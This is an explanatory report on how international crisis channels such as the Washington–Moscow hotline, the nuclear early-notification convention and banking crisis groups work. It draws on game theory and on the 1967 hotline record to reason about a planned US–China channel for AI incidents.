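# What makes an international crisis channel usable: evidence from nuclear, epidemic and banking emergencies, and its bearing on AI incidents

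## What crisis channels are and how they are meant to work

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement by which governments warn one another, consult or act together in an emergency. Governments can also call an ambassador or make a speech, but a crisis channel is set up before the emergency, so the equipment is in place, someone is on duty, and both sides know roughly what the messages are for. States have built such channels for the danger of nuclear war, reactor accidents, epidemics and failing banks, and are now starting to build them for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI).

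Most channels belong to one of three types. A direct line, or hotline, is a dedicated communication link between two governments or their armed forces, and the best-known one joins Washington and Moscow under a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) between the United States and the Soviet Union. A notification agreement is a commitment to tell other states about a defined kind of event, usually within a set time; under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, a country whose accident may send radioactive material over a border must warn the countries at risk. A joint response body is a standing group of authorities from several countries that plans for and manages an emergency together. Examples are the crisis management groups in which regulators, central banks and finance ministries from several countries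 prepare for the failure of a very large bank, as the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024) recommends. (The FSB, or Financial Stability Board, coordinates the work of national financial authorities; its standards do not bind them in law.)

Direct lines, notification agreements and joint response bodies do different jobs. Leaders can write whatever they like over a direct line. Its purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, is to reduce the danger of accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. A notification agreement covers one kind of event, and countries mostly use it to share information with others that need it. Members of a joint response body must also decide who will do what. In practice the types overlap. For instance, the agreements behind the bank groups contain duties to notify, and the nuclear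 convention allows its members to add bilateral arrangements.

### The parts of a channel

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha (2026) finds that regimes for nuclear safety, epidemics and critical infrastructure share an advance commitment to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and a standing place to meet. For an official who has to use a channel at night, these mean in practice a trigger, a contact point, a message format, clearance and an expected reply.

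The trigger is the agreed description of the event that calls for using the channel. Governments have defined triggers both very loosely and very tightly. The only trigger in the 1963 memorandum is the phrase "for use in time of emergency". *Hotline*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a somewhat fuller American position at the time, that the line should generally be reserved for emergencies, such as a military crisis that seemed to threaten either country directly and moved too fast for normal consultation.

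The nuclear convention is far more exact about which accidents states must report. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, ranging from reactors to the radioactive power sources on spacecraft. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another state. States may report lesser accidents but have no duty to.

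A loose trigger leaves leaders free not to use the channel, while a precise one makes silence a breach that other governments can point to. But officials can still argue about whether an event has crossed a precise threshold, and the government with the accident on its own soil makes that judgement first. Mengesha expects more trouble of this kind with AI incidents (events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm), because such harms often lack the clear boundaries of a reactor leak or a disease outbreak.

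The contact point is the named office that sends and receives messages. Under the convention, each state must tell the others which office this is, keep it available continuously and report any change promptly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, maintains the list of contact points to keep it current. For the Moscow–Washington line, each government had to name the agencies responsible for maintaining the link and transmitting messages promptly. Each also had to keep the link working continuously, and operators were to switch to a radio circuit if the telegraph wire failed.

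Message formats specify what a message contains and in what language. The 1963 line carried text, not speech. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each government supplied the other with telegraph machines for its own language, so the receiving side translated from the sender's exact words. The convention lists the contents of a notification: the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility, the cause, the character of the release, the weather, the monitoring results, the protective measures, and how the release will probably behave. A state sends what it has and supplements it later, since nobody has all of this in the first hour. The IAEA also publishes a manual that explains to national authorities how to notify other countries and request help. Mengesha gives the agency's standard terms for classifying incidents as an example of a shared vocabulary, which spares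 officials from negotiating the meaning of words during a crisis.

Clearance is the internal approval an official needs before sending or answering a message. International agreements barely cover it because each government arranges its own hierarchy. The nuclear convention requires notification "forthwith" but leaves each government to decide who may approve it. The FSB's standard goes further into domestic arrangements than the nuclear texts by asking countries to remove legal obstacles to sharing information about a particular bank, both in normal times and in a crisis, while allowing that the most sensitive material may have to stay among top officials. Each layer of approval gives some protection against a rash or mistaken message but takes time.

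Agreements vary most in the reply they lead a sender to expect. Under the 1963 memorandum, a government must deliver an incoming message promptly to its leader, but the leader has no obligation to answer, so a sender who hears nothing cannot tell whether the leader is still deciding, has refused or has not seen the message. The nuclear convention requires a prompt response when an affected state asks for more information, but only "as far as is reasonably practicable". In banking, the FSB says the authority in the bank's home country should inform and consult host countries when the bank's position worsens and before any significant action. Host authorities should do the same before acting on their own, and top officials should meet at least once a year.

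### From warning to action in five steps

A channel is usable if a warning can be sent, received, understood, believed and acted on in time. Each step is easiest to understand through an imaginary case.

Suppose a reactor near a border begins to leak at two in the morning. Before a warning can go out, the plant's operator has to tell the national regulator, somebody has to decide that the leak meets the trigger, and whoever holds clearance must be woken to approve the message. The warning can fail at any of these steps. A government can warn others only of what it knows, and when technology is in private hands, that depends on companies reporting to it. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, published by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, says Washington and Beijing would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies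 to report serious incidents.

To receive a message, the other country needs a duty officer at the desk who can pass it up to somebody with authority. Understanding it takes people who can read the language and interpret the figures. An estimate of how much radioactive material escaped and how high the plume rose means little to a night clerk in a foreign ministry.

Officials in the neighbouring country may then wonder whether the figures understate the leak. Independent detection, the ability of other states to discover an event without being told, helps a great deal because they can compare the message with readings from their own radiation monitors. Under the convention, a member that has no nuclear activities and borders a non-member with a nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to study the building of a suitable monitoring system.

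The neighbour then has to do something useful before the cloud arrives, such as telling people to stay indoors. Useful action can also mean holding back, as when a leader reads that a missile launch was an accident, believes it and does not retaliate, or when a host regulator leaves the local branch of a foreign bank alone because the home authority has explained its plan. The time available depends on the hazard. A missile leaves minutes to act, and a radioactive cloud perhaps hours or days. For a failing bank, the FSB wants firms to be able to produce the essential information within a short period, such as 24 hours.

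The steps form a chain, so the channel works only if every one of them succeeds. Suppose that each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, provided that the steps before it have succeeded. The whole chain then succeeds about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If the neighbour believes only one warning in five, the figure falls to about 13 per cent, and even perfect equipment, staffing and translation could not raise it above 20. These numbers are invented, but they show why a new cable or a better telephone may change nothing between two governments whose real difficulty is that one will not speak or the other will not believe. Delays add up along the chain, so an hour lost over clearance leaves an hour less for everyone at later steps.

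### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

It is not known how many disasters these channels have prevented, partly because much of the record is secret. The Arms Control Association points out that no official list of the occasions on which Washington and Moscow used their hotline has ever been made public. Under the nuclear convention, a state may supply information in confidence, and regulators who steady a weak bank have good reason to keep quiet about it. The public record could also be biased in either direction. It may make channels look worse than they are, because failures produce visible crises while successes may go unnoticed. It may also make them look better, because governments choose what to declassify and officials like to praise the tools they used.

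Channels also tend to follow a crisis that has shown the need for them. The Moscow–Washington line came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the nuclear convention after Chernobyl, and the FSB's standard in 2011, after the financial crisis of 2008. Comparing the years before and after a channel was set up is therefore a poor test of its effect. Extreme events are rare, so quieter years would probably have followed anyway, and a frightened government usually changes several things at once. Comparing pairs of countries with and without a direct line is no easier. Rivals who fear a war are the most likely to want a line, which would make lines seem to go with conflict. But lines could also seem to bring peace, because rivals find it easier to agree on one when their relations are already improving.

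A channel's effect is also hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If two leaders exchange messages during a war between their allies and the war does not spread, the messages may have helped. Or perhaps neither leader wanted a wider war, and their ambassadors would have said so a few hours later. Similarly, a crisis that ends badly despite a channel might have ended worse without it.

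The five steps partly avoid this problem. Whether a message prevented a war depends on what would have happened without it, which no one can observe, but records sometimes show whether the message was sent, how long it took and whether anyone replied. A single documented unanswered call is enough to show that a channel can fail at that step. Successes are harder to interpret, so a failure may well teach more than a success.

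Different kinds of evidence help with different steps. Theory helps to identify where a government has a motive to stay silent or to disbelieve a message, and so where to look. Declassified messages and their timestamps are good evidence of sending, delivery and reply, but much weaker evidence of belief, since a polite answer does not prove that the reader was convinced. Case reports by journalists, historians and participants cover crises whose files remain closed, though an official who complains that the other side never picked up may have a reputation to protect. Inquiries that can question witnesses and obtain internal papers are probably the best source on clearance, which outsiders almost never see, but governments mostly order them after something has gone wrong.

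Statistical studies can compare many disputes with a channel to many without one, but their results are hard to interpret because the countries that build channels may differ from those that don't. Organisers can repeat tests and drills and count the results, for example by messaging every contact point at an awkward hour and seeing how many reply. Drills are a good way to measure whether messages are received, but they reveal little about candour because governments don't have to disclose anything embarrassing in an exercise. The evidence on banking groups has a similar gap. The FSB's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2026) concentrates on activities that improve preparedness, not on cooperation in an actual crisis, although the FSB has now added a note on what its members observed after the bank failures of 2023.

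The question is pressing because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), which draws on a White House fact sheet, nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese side, gives any detail of what would trigger its use, its contact points or the reply either government should expect.

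## Why governments stay silent, and when a warning is believed

Good equipment and a duty officer who reads the language will get a message received and understood, but whether one government sends it and the other believes it depends on what each wants. Much of the theory on this comes from two Americans, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist James Fearon. Schelling worked out in the late 1950s why enemies who both want to avoid a war still need to talk, and Fearon explained in 1995 why their talk often changes nobody's mind.

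### Why enemies need a channel

Schelling (1960) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that most conflicts are also partnerships of a sort, since some outcomes are worse for both sides than others. He uses the example of Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins only by avoiding Moriarty, he gains nothing by telling him the truth. If both win a prize by meeting, one truthful message would be enough to bring them together. Schelling is most interested in a mixed case, in which both gain by meeting but each prefers a different station. Nuclear rivals are in roughly that position, because neither wants an all-out war but each wants to come out ahead in the dispute.

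Rivals can sometimes coordinate without communicating. Schelling thinks gas stayed out of the Second World War largely by tacit agreement, and that the agreement held because "no gas" is a simple rule. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Silent bargaining therefore tends to settle on conspicuous limits, such as a river or a total ban, and the two sides may not find one in time. With a stray missile or a leaking reactor, there is no obvious limit for both sides to settle on, so somebody has to explain what happened.

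For this reason Schelling wanted governments to settle in advance who would send and receive messages, on what authority and with what equipment, and who would take over if those people or machines were destroyed. If both sides were trying to limit a nuclear war, twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact might ruin the attempt. His later book, *Arms and Influence*, cites the hotline as proof that nobody should assume such links already exist. In passages that appear in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026), Schelling recalls that some people were astonished to learn in 1963 that leaders lacked the kind of telephone link anyone could use to ring their mother.

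A rival may have a reason to refuse even this much planning. American willingness to answer a local attack with nuclear weapons depended on how confident Washington was that the fighting would stay limited. By declining to discuss limits, Moscow could weaken both that confidence and the American threat. Schelling compares the two governments to parachutists in one plane. If one of them won't discuss where they would meet after a jump, the other has to be more careful with the plane. So a government may avoid a crisis channel because it fears the channel would make its opponent bolder.

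But a government need not wait for its rival to sign anything before it publishes its own contact point and describes what an accident message from it would look like. The same reasoning applies to two parachutists. If one happens to remark that he would head for the highest hill, the other will probably go there too when the engine fails, because he has no better plan.

Schelling thought that none of this required trust. *Arms and Influence* retells Xenophon's story of a Greek commander, stranded in Persia, who asked to meet his Persian counterpart to end their mutual suspicion. The Persians used the meeting to kill the Greek leaders. Schelling concludes that the Greeks were wrong to suppose that only trust could make distrust less dangerous. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, he wrote that the common interest in avoiding an accidental war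 "does not depend on trust and good faith". Ancient rulers who hated each other exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and swapped spies so that each would have authentic information about the other.

### Why an assurance may change nothing

Fearon reasons that because war is costly for both sides, there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He asks why leaders don't find it by telling each other how strong they are and what they would fight for.

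*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) models a state A that can seize something, such as territory, from a state B, which must then accept the loss or fight. A does not know how much a war would hurt B. Suppose B can first announce, without any penalty, what it would fight for. If A seized less after a tough announcement, B would make one whether or not it intended to fight. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and seizes as much as it would have anyway, so the risk of war does not change. (The proof leaves aside cases in which A picks its demand at random.) Game theorists call such a message cheap talk.

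Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true and it arrived, but German leaders expected the Russians to talk like that whatever they intended. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the ambassador in London reported that Britain might join France and Russia, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg suspected that the British and French thought Germany was bluffing and were bluffing in return. Of the five steps, these warnings failed at belief, and a faster line would probably not have helped.

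Bethmann also had a motive for silence. He avoided asking Britain pointed questions about what it would do, because they might have revealed how far Germany was backing Austria and made Germany look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was much harder for anyone to back down.

Fearon's other case, the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, shows that a government may also stay silent because disclosure would help its rival. The Russians were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once, and he knew far more than the Russians about the quality of the reformed Japanese army. Japan could not correct the Russian mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts and explaining how Japan meant to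 win would have spoiled the plan. Honest disclosure after an accident can also help a rival by exposing a weakness. Schelling mentions a time when hurricane winds immobilised a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force. A rival with exact and immediate news of that would have known when to strike.

Fearon thinks a message becomes informative when a bluffing government would be unwilling to send it. Leaders can send such a message by mobilising troops, signing an alliance, or risking their standing at home if they break their word. These methods suit a government poorly when it is trying to calm an emergency, because the most convincing signals are often those that create a real risk of war. Fearon also says that repeated dealings in similar situations can build a reputation. That may be the best theoretical argument for routine traffic, meaning ordinary messages sent when there is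 no emergency, because a reader who has checked fifty dull messages has some basis for judging an alarming one. A study of private signals in the Cold War, discussed later with the statistical evidence, tests how far governments discount what they hear in confidence.

### When a costless message can still inform

A government reading a message can ask whether a sender with bad intentions would have sent the same words. Schelling imagines a nuclear explosion at one of the Soviet Union's own bases. A quick note from Moscow saying that it knew the explosion was an accident, and did not see it as the start of an American attack, might well be enough to reassure Washington, since hardly anyone would blow up their own base to make a lie convincing. If American aircraft were flying towards the Soviet border on a limited mission elsewhere, a message from Washington saying that they were not coming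 to attack would be harder to believe, because Washington would say the same thing if they were.

The two writers differ somewhat over how much plain reassurance can do when both sides simply fear each other. In one of Schelling's examples, each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it surprises the other, −0.5 if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack. With these payoffs, a side does better to hold back if the chance that the other will attack is below one half. A message that lowers its estimate of that chance from 60 to 40 per cent would therefore prevent it from attacking.

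Fearon calls this a coordination problem and finds it far-fetched that two states would struggle to solve it by talking if it were their only problem. That seems right for two governments that are merely frightened. But a government that had already decided to attack would send the same reassurance, because it gains if the other side doesn't attack at the same time. In Schelling's figures, a successful surprise attack scores 0.5 and a simultaneous attack scores 0. The government receiving the message therefore still needs a reason to think the sender hasn't already decided to attack, which is why Schelling puts more weight on proof than on reassurance.

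When a sender's and receiver's interests only partly align, cheap talk can carry some information, but only coarsely. According to a lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a sender and receiver who want the same thing can tell each other everything, while messages carry no information if their interests are exactly opposed. The lecture traces the work on intermediate cases to Schelling's remarks about this contrast. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a sender in such a case will in effect report only the broad range in which the truth lies.

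An invented example based on their model shows why. Suppose an accident's severity runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the neighbouring country matches its precautions to the severity it expects. The home government fears panic and lost trade, so it wants those precautions to be 10 points milder than the true severity warrants. If the neighbour believed exact figures, the government would understate each one by 10 points, so exact figures can't be believed. But it can credibly say whether the severity is above or below 70, and the neighbour will then prepare for 85 or 35. At exactly 70, the government wants precautions at 60, which is 25 points from either response. Below 70 it prefers the milder response, and above 70 the stronger one, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If it wanted precautions 25 points milder, the neighbour could learn nothing from its messages.

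This is an argument for a short scale with a few broad levels when a channel connects governments that only partly trust each other. Laboratory results in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* broadly agree with the theory. Messages became less informative as the sender's and receiver's preferences diverged.

Silence becomes suspicious once the receiver can check a government's claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most theoretical work assumes either that senders can lie freely or that they can withhold information but not falsify it. Under the second assumption, the receiver will ask why a government with good news has not shown the evidence.

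Schelling distinguished between inspection that catches a cheat and inspection that lets an innocent government prove its innocence, which may take much less inspection. Radar that would miss a sneak attack can still detect planes whose pilots want to be seen and fly in front of it. Schelling therefore argued for building more inspection capacity than an agreement strictly needs. If inspectors monitoring a nuclear test ban had their own transport and communications, for instance, the two governments could also use them to verify each other's claims in an unrelated crisis.

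### An illustration of the decision to notify

These motives can go into a small model of a government that has had an accident and must choose whether to tell others. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

Let C be the cost of reporting, such as lost trade, embarrassment or an exposed weakness. For an outbreak of disease C is largely lost trade and travel, which some of the statistical studies covered later try to measure. Let H be the value of the help that a report brings. A government that reports therefore bears a net cost of C − H. If it keeps quiet, others find out anyway with probability p. It then bears the same cost C, plus an extra penalty P for the concealment, and gets no help. Its expected cost is p(C + P), and reporting pays when

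C − H < p(C + P)

or, put another way, when p is greater than (C − H) ÷ (C + P).

| Case | C | H | P | Reporting pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Cheaper reporting | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.36 |
| More help | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Heavier penalty | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.40 |

In the starting case, a government does best to stay silent unless it thinks the accident is more likely than not to be discovered. Designers can lower that threshold by reducing what a government loses when it reports, for example by having other states agree not to close their borders without good reason or to keep the details confidential. They can also make sure that governments that report actually get help. Adding 1 to the help in the starting case lowers the threshold to 0.47, while taking 1 off the loss lowers it only to 0.50. Help has the larger effect because only a government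 that reports receives it, whereas a smaller loss also benefits one that hides the accident and gets caught. If the help is worth more than the loss from reporting, a government does better to report even when nobody else could ever find out.

Penalties for silence deter little when detection is unlikely. If the chance of discovery, p, is only one in ten, the penalty, P, has to be above 70, seven times the cost of reporting, before the government where the crisis started will report it. Few states could impose a penalty that large on a powerful neighbour. Independent detection raises p, which makes silence harder to maintain, and it also makes honest reports easier to believe.

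### Weak steps and slow steps

Even when a government is willing to send a warning, the other steps must also succeed. The 59 per cent chance worked out earlier, for five steps that each succeed nine times in ten, assumes that the steps fail independently. The figure would be 50 per cent if no two steps ever failed in the same emergency, and 90 per cent if all five always failed together. Failures in real channels probably tend to cluster, since the hostility that makes one government slow to clear a message also makes the other slow to believe it. Clustering raises the overall chance of success, but the failures would tend to come in the emergencies where the two governments trust each other least.

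The leaking reactor example can also illustrate delays, using invented times. The operator takes 40 minutes to tell the regulator, and clearance takes three hours. Transmission takes 20 minutes and translation 30. The neighbour spends an hour comparing the message with its own radiation readings and half an hour ordering people indoors. The total is six hours. An instantaneous cable would cut that to 5 hours 40 minutes, while halving the clearance time would cut it to 4 hours 30 minutes. If the cloud arrives after five hours, only the faster clearance gets the order out in time. Letting a duty officer send a bare alert without clearance can save even more time, because the neighbour can wake its own experts while the full message is waiting for a signature.

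### Where the theory is too simple

Fearon acknowledges that the article treats each state as a single rational actor and leaves out leaders who start wars whose burden falls on other people, though Fearon thinks such leaders are very important in practice. Schelling already doubted the single-actor assumption in 1960, when *The Strategy of Conflict* described a government's decisions in a crisis as depending on who is in the room, which studies are finished and who has delegated authority. *Reciprocal Measures* adds that a government speaks "with many voices", and that nobody should expect a huge bureaucracy to convey a coherent message to a suspicious enemy.

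The inequality gives a different result for an individual official inside such a bureaucracy. Consider a regional official whose career would suffer 10 points of damage from a report. Foreign help goes to the country and the foreign penalty falls on the ministry, so H and P are both zero for the official. The threshold is then 1, which means the official at best breaks even by reporting, even if discovery is certain. Treaty penalties can't reach this official, but domestic laws that protect people who report and punish those who conceal might. It can also help if many people are involved, since every extra person who knows about an accident may leak it, which raises p.

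Putting leaders directly in touch avoids some of these layers but has drawbacks. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that the American–Russian line bypasses the normal policy process by design and can temporarily cut most of the government and the military out of the exchange. A leader may then answer without knowing what the intelligence services know. Miller adds that clarity and speed are not always welcome, because a little ambiguity can let a leader back down without losing face.

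The model also assumes that the government knows what has happened, but in the first hours it often doesn't. Suppose an alarming reading has an even chance of being a real accident, and a false alarm costs as much to report as a true one but leaves nothing for others to discover if the government stays silent. With the starting case's numbers, reporting immediately has an expected cost of 9, while silence has an expected cost of at most 7.5, even if others are certain to discover a real accident. It is therefore rational for the government to wait for better information, and the neighbour loses the hours in which a warning would have been most useful.

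Governments should reduce the penalty for mistaken alarms. If a report that proved false lost a state 2 points instead of 10, the expected loss from reporting would fall to 5, and reporting would be the better choice once the chance of discovery was above two in three. The nuclear convention helps somewhat by letting a state send the information it has and add to it later. But the penalty depends mostly on the governments that receive the alarm, and on whether they can accept a correction the next morning before they have closed the border.

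## What passed over the American–Soviet and American–Russian lines, 1963–2026

The line Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 has a longer record than almost any other crisis channel. Much of its traffic is still secret, but the messages of one week in June 1967 are public, along with typed notes of when operators sent, received and translated most of them.

### From slow telegrams to a written line

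Miller writes that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, ordinary diplomatic channels sometimes delayed messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, by many hours. By the usual account, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which hinted at a settlement, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form. A second, tougher letter followed before Kennedy had answered, and his advisers had to guess which one represented Soviet policy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving telegrams to a Western Union messenger and hoping he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. Khrushchev once broadcast a reply over Radio Moscow because that was quicker.

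A direct line had been suggested without success as early as 1958. The United States proposed it again in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed in June. It was their first bilateral arms control agreement, and they may have reached it easily because it required so little of them. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, note that the text does not oblige either government to use the line. They suspect this was a compromise, because both governments may have feared that a hotline would weaken deterrence.

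The designers chose text over speech because they expected live interpretation to produce errors and live conversation to become heated. Text also gives the receiving leader time to consult before answering. The operators encrypted messages with one-time tapes, which are random keys that are never reused. These are unbreakable if used properly, and they let each government protect its messages without showing the other its own ciphers. Under the *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* (Federation of American Scientists), the United States chose the encoding machines and sold the Soviet Union its set at cost.

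According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Operators also used the backup radio circuit for maintenance messages. The backup was a sensible precaution, since a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable in 1965. Operators have sent test messages around the clock, by most accounts every hour and often using passages from literature. The tests let them check that the line still works when it is not otherwise in use.

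In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to the line because accidents on the ground kept interrupting the older system, and the circuits came into service in January 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines. The State Department's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) says that these were much faster than teletype and could carry maps, charts and drawings, which can show the position of a ship or a front line more clearly than text can. Since January 2008 a dedicated computer network has carried the leaders' messages as e-mail, and operators have coordinated in a separate chat program.

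The 1971 accidents agreement, signed on the same day as the satellite upgrade agreement, specified events that required a message, which the line's original memorandum had not done. Each government agreed to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each also agreed to warn the other if its radars picked up unidentified objects or something interfered with its warning systems, and to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. The public record contains no well-documented case of either government using the line for such an accident. Some writers say Moscow used it in December 1984 to explain a stray Soviet missile that had crashed in Finland, but the story seems to rest on a British tabloid report.

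### The June 1967 war, message by message

On 5 June 1967 Israel went to war with Egypt, and soon with Jordan and Syria. The United States was Israel's main backer and the Soviet Union armed the Arab states, so each superpower feared being drawn into the fighting. The State Department's *Editorial Note* counts twenty messages over the line by 10 June and describes the first as the first substantive use since 1963. Earlier traffic was apparently ceremonial. The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a private website, mentions only New Year's greetings, while Taylor and Bean date the first official use to Kennedy's assassination. Miller points out that neither government used the line in the weeks of rising tension before the war.

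Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent the first message at 7:47 a.m. Washington time, and it arrived at 7:59. He wanted the Americans to use their influence with Israel to stop the fighting. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, learned this, he had the line extended to the White House. *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1968 record by Davis, a White House staff member, includes an account from Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador who had been in the room. According to Thompson, the Soviet side asked more than once whether President Johnson was physically at the machine, and would not start until he was.

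Johnson's first message was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin" because American operators had asked the Moscow operators how to address the premier and copied their answer. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, who was at the Moscow end, was startled, and the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Dobrynin guessed what had happened. In the text itself, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson welcomed Kosygin's note and promised to use all of America's influence to end the fighting.

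A fast line helps little when a government is slow to decide, as the Soviet government was the next day. On the morning of 6 June Johnson complained to Kosygin that Soviet press and radio were accusing the United States of taking part in the attack, and urged him to support an American resolution at the United Nations for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In that time the Soviet delegate in New York, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a simple ceasefire without withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's Arab allies. Thompson believed that Washington would probably have settled for the version with withdrawal. In his evening message Johnson held the Soviet Union to what Fedorenko had agreed. The failure seems to have been inside the Soviet government, between the Kremlin and its mission in New York.

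On 7 June the leaders exchanged one message each, and Johnson then pressed the warring governments to obey the ceasefire. People most often cite the next day's exchange as the line's success. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off Egypt, and American carriers launched aircraft towards it. Soviet observers might have mistaken the American aircraft for an intervention. Johnson told Kosygin that they were going only to investigate, and Kosygin replied about an hour later that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt. Thompson thought this was a very successful use of the line and that it made a big impression on the Russians.

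Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a copy of the official records, makes the success look smaller. An American official had telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same news at 10:15 a.m., and at about 10:40 the fleet commander ordered the carriers to recall their strikes. Johnson approved the message at 11:00, operators sent it at 11:17, and it reached Moscow at 11:24, when the danger it was meant to explain was nearly over. Its assurance was also incomplete. Johnson wrote that investigation was the flight's "sole purpose", but the fleet's original orders had authorised pilots to use force, including destruction, to protect the ship. Kosygin's reply referred to a "Liberty Type Ship", as though Liberty were a class of vessel, and a State Department official had to correct that by telephone. The message probably did more to show good faith than to prevent a clash.

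The danger was greatest on 10 June 1967, when Israeli troops were still advancing in Syria after the ceasefire vote. At 8:48 a.m. Kosygin wrote that if the fighting did not stop in the next few hours, the Soviet Union would take an "independent decision", which might bring the two powers into a clash and lead to "a grave catastrophe". He added that Moscow would warn Israel that the Soviet Union was ready to take "necessary actions", including military ones. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure that it contained the word "military", which would have been harder to do in a telephone call.

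*Memorandum for the Record*, by the White House aide Saunders, gives the recollections of CIA director Richard Helms. People in the Situation Room spoke in the lowest voices Helms had ever heard at such a meeting. While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara asked whether to turn the Sixth Fleet, then in the Mediterranean, towards the east. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines were following the fleet and would report the turn to Moscow at once. Johnson returned and agreed, and McNamara gave the order over a secure telephone. The written order called the move precautionary, set a moderate speed, barred the ships from going near the coast and told commanders not to explain the move to the press.

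Johnson replied over the line with a calm message that included the latest Israeli assurances, although some advisers worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. He also used the fleet to send a costly signal that the Soviet navy could see, which is the kind of evidence Fearon thinks cheap talk cannot supply.

At 9:44 Kosygin answered that the American information was wrong. He wrote that Moscow was in constant touch with Damascus and that Israel was attacking with tanks, aircraft and artillery. Johnson's staff could not check this because the United States had no working embassy in Syria, so Helms tried to reach friendly governments that did. An American official warned the Israeli ambassador that the assurances had better be true, or Washington's credibility with the Russians would suffer. The televised Security Council meeting then showed that Israel would accept the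 UN's arrangements for a ceasefire. Johnson passed this on at 10:58 and asked Kosygin to press Syria to do the same. Kosygin replied at 11:31 that fighting continued near the town of Kuneitra but that contact should go on. Johnson closed the exchange at 11:58, saying that the military action seemed to be ending.

McNamara later summarised Kosygin's threat as "if you want war, you will get war", which is much blunter than the text. Miller thinks the line intensified the crisis at that moment. Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar of nuclear command systems, thought the same messages may have helped prevent a confrontation. The timings do not show which of them is right. Kosygin's second message, at 9:44, no longer threatened Soviet military action, but it went out only five minutes after American operators sent Johnson's calm reply. The written fleet order dates from 11:22, though McNamara's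 telephone call came earlier, at a time nobody recorded. It is therefore hard to attribute the change of tone to the ships, and not much easier to attribute it to Johnson's wording.

The fighting stopped once Israel had achieved its aims on the ground. The American ambassador in Tel Aviv reported that evening that Israel had accepted an effective ceasefire because its position at the Security Council was deteriorating, American anxiety was plain, and its forces had overextended themselves in Syria. Kosygin's threat added to the American anxiety, but Washington had sent Israel an urgent warning the night before, and Soviet diplomats in New York spoke to their American counterparts of military measures the same day. Without the line, the threat would probably still have reached Johnson, but later and with less authority.

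The official notes are better evidence on speed. The table covers six Soviet messages that Johnson answered. Its times come from the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, with those for 8 June taken from the Jewish Virtual Library's copy.

| Soviet message sent | Minutes to reach Johnson | Minutes to approve a reply | Minutes to send it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June, 6:07 p.m. | 8 | 90 | 38 | 136 |
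| 7 June, 8:18 a.m. | 16 | 146 | 18 | 180 |
| 8 June, 9:48 a.m. | 43 | 64 | 26 | 133 |
| 10 June, 8:48 a.m. | 17 | 25 | 9 | 51 |
| 10 June, 9:44 a.m. | 21 | 45 | 8 | 74 |
| 10 June, 11:31 a.m. | 12 | 11 | 4 | 27 |

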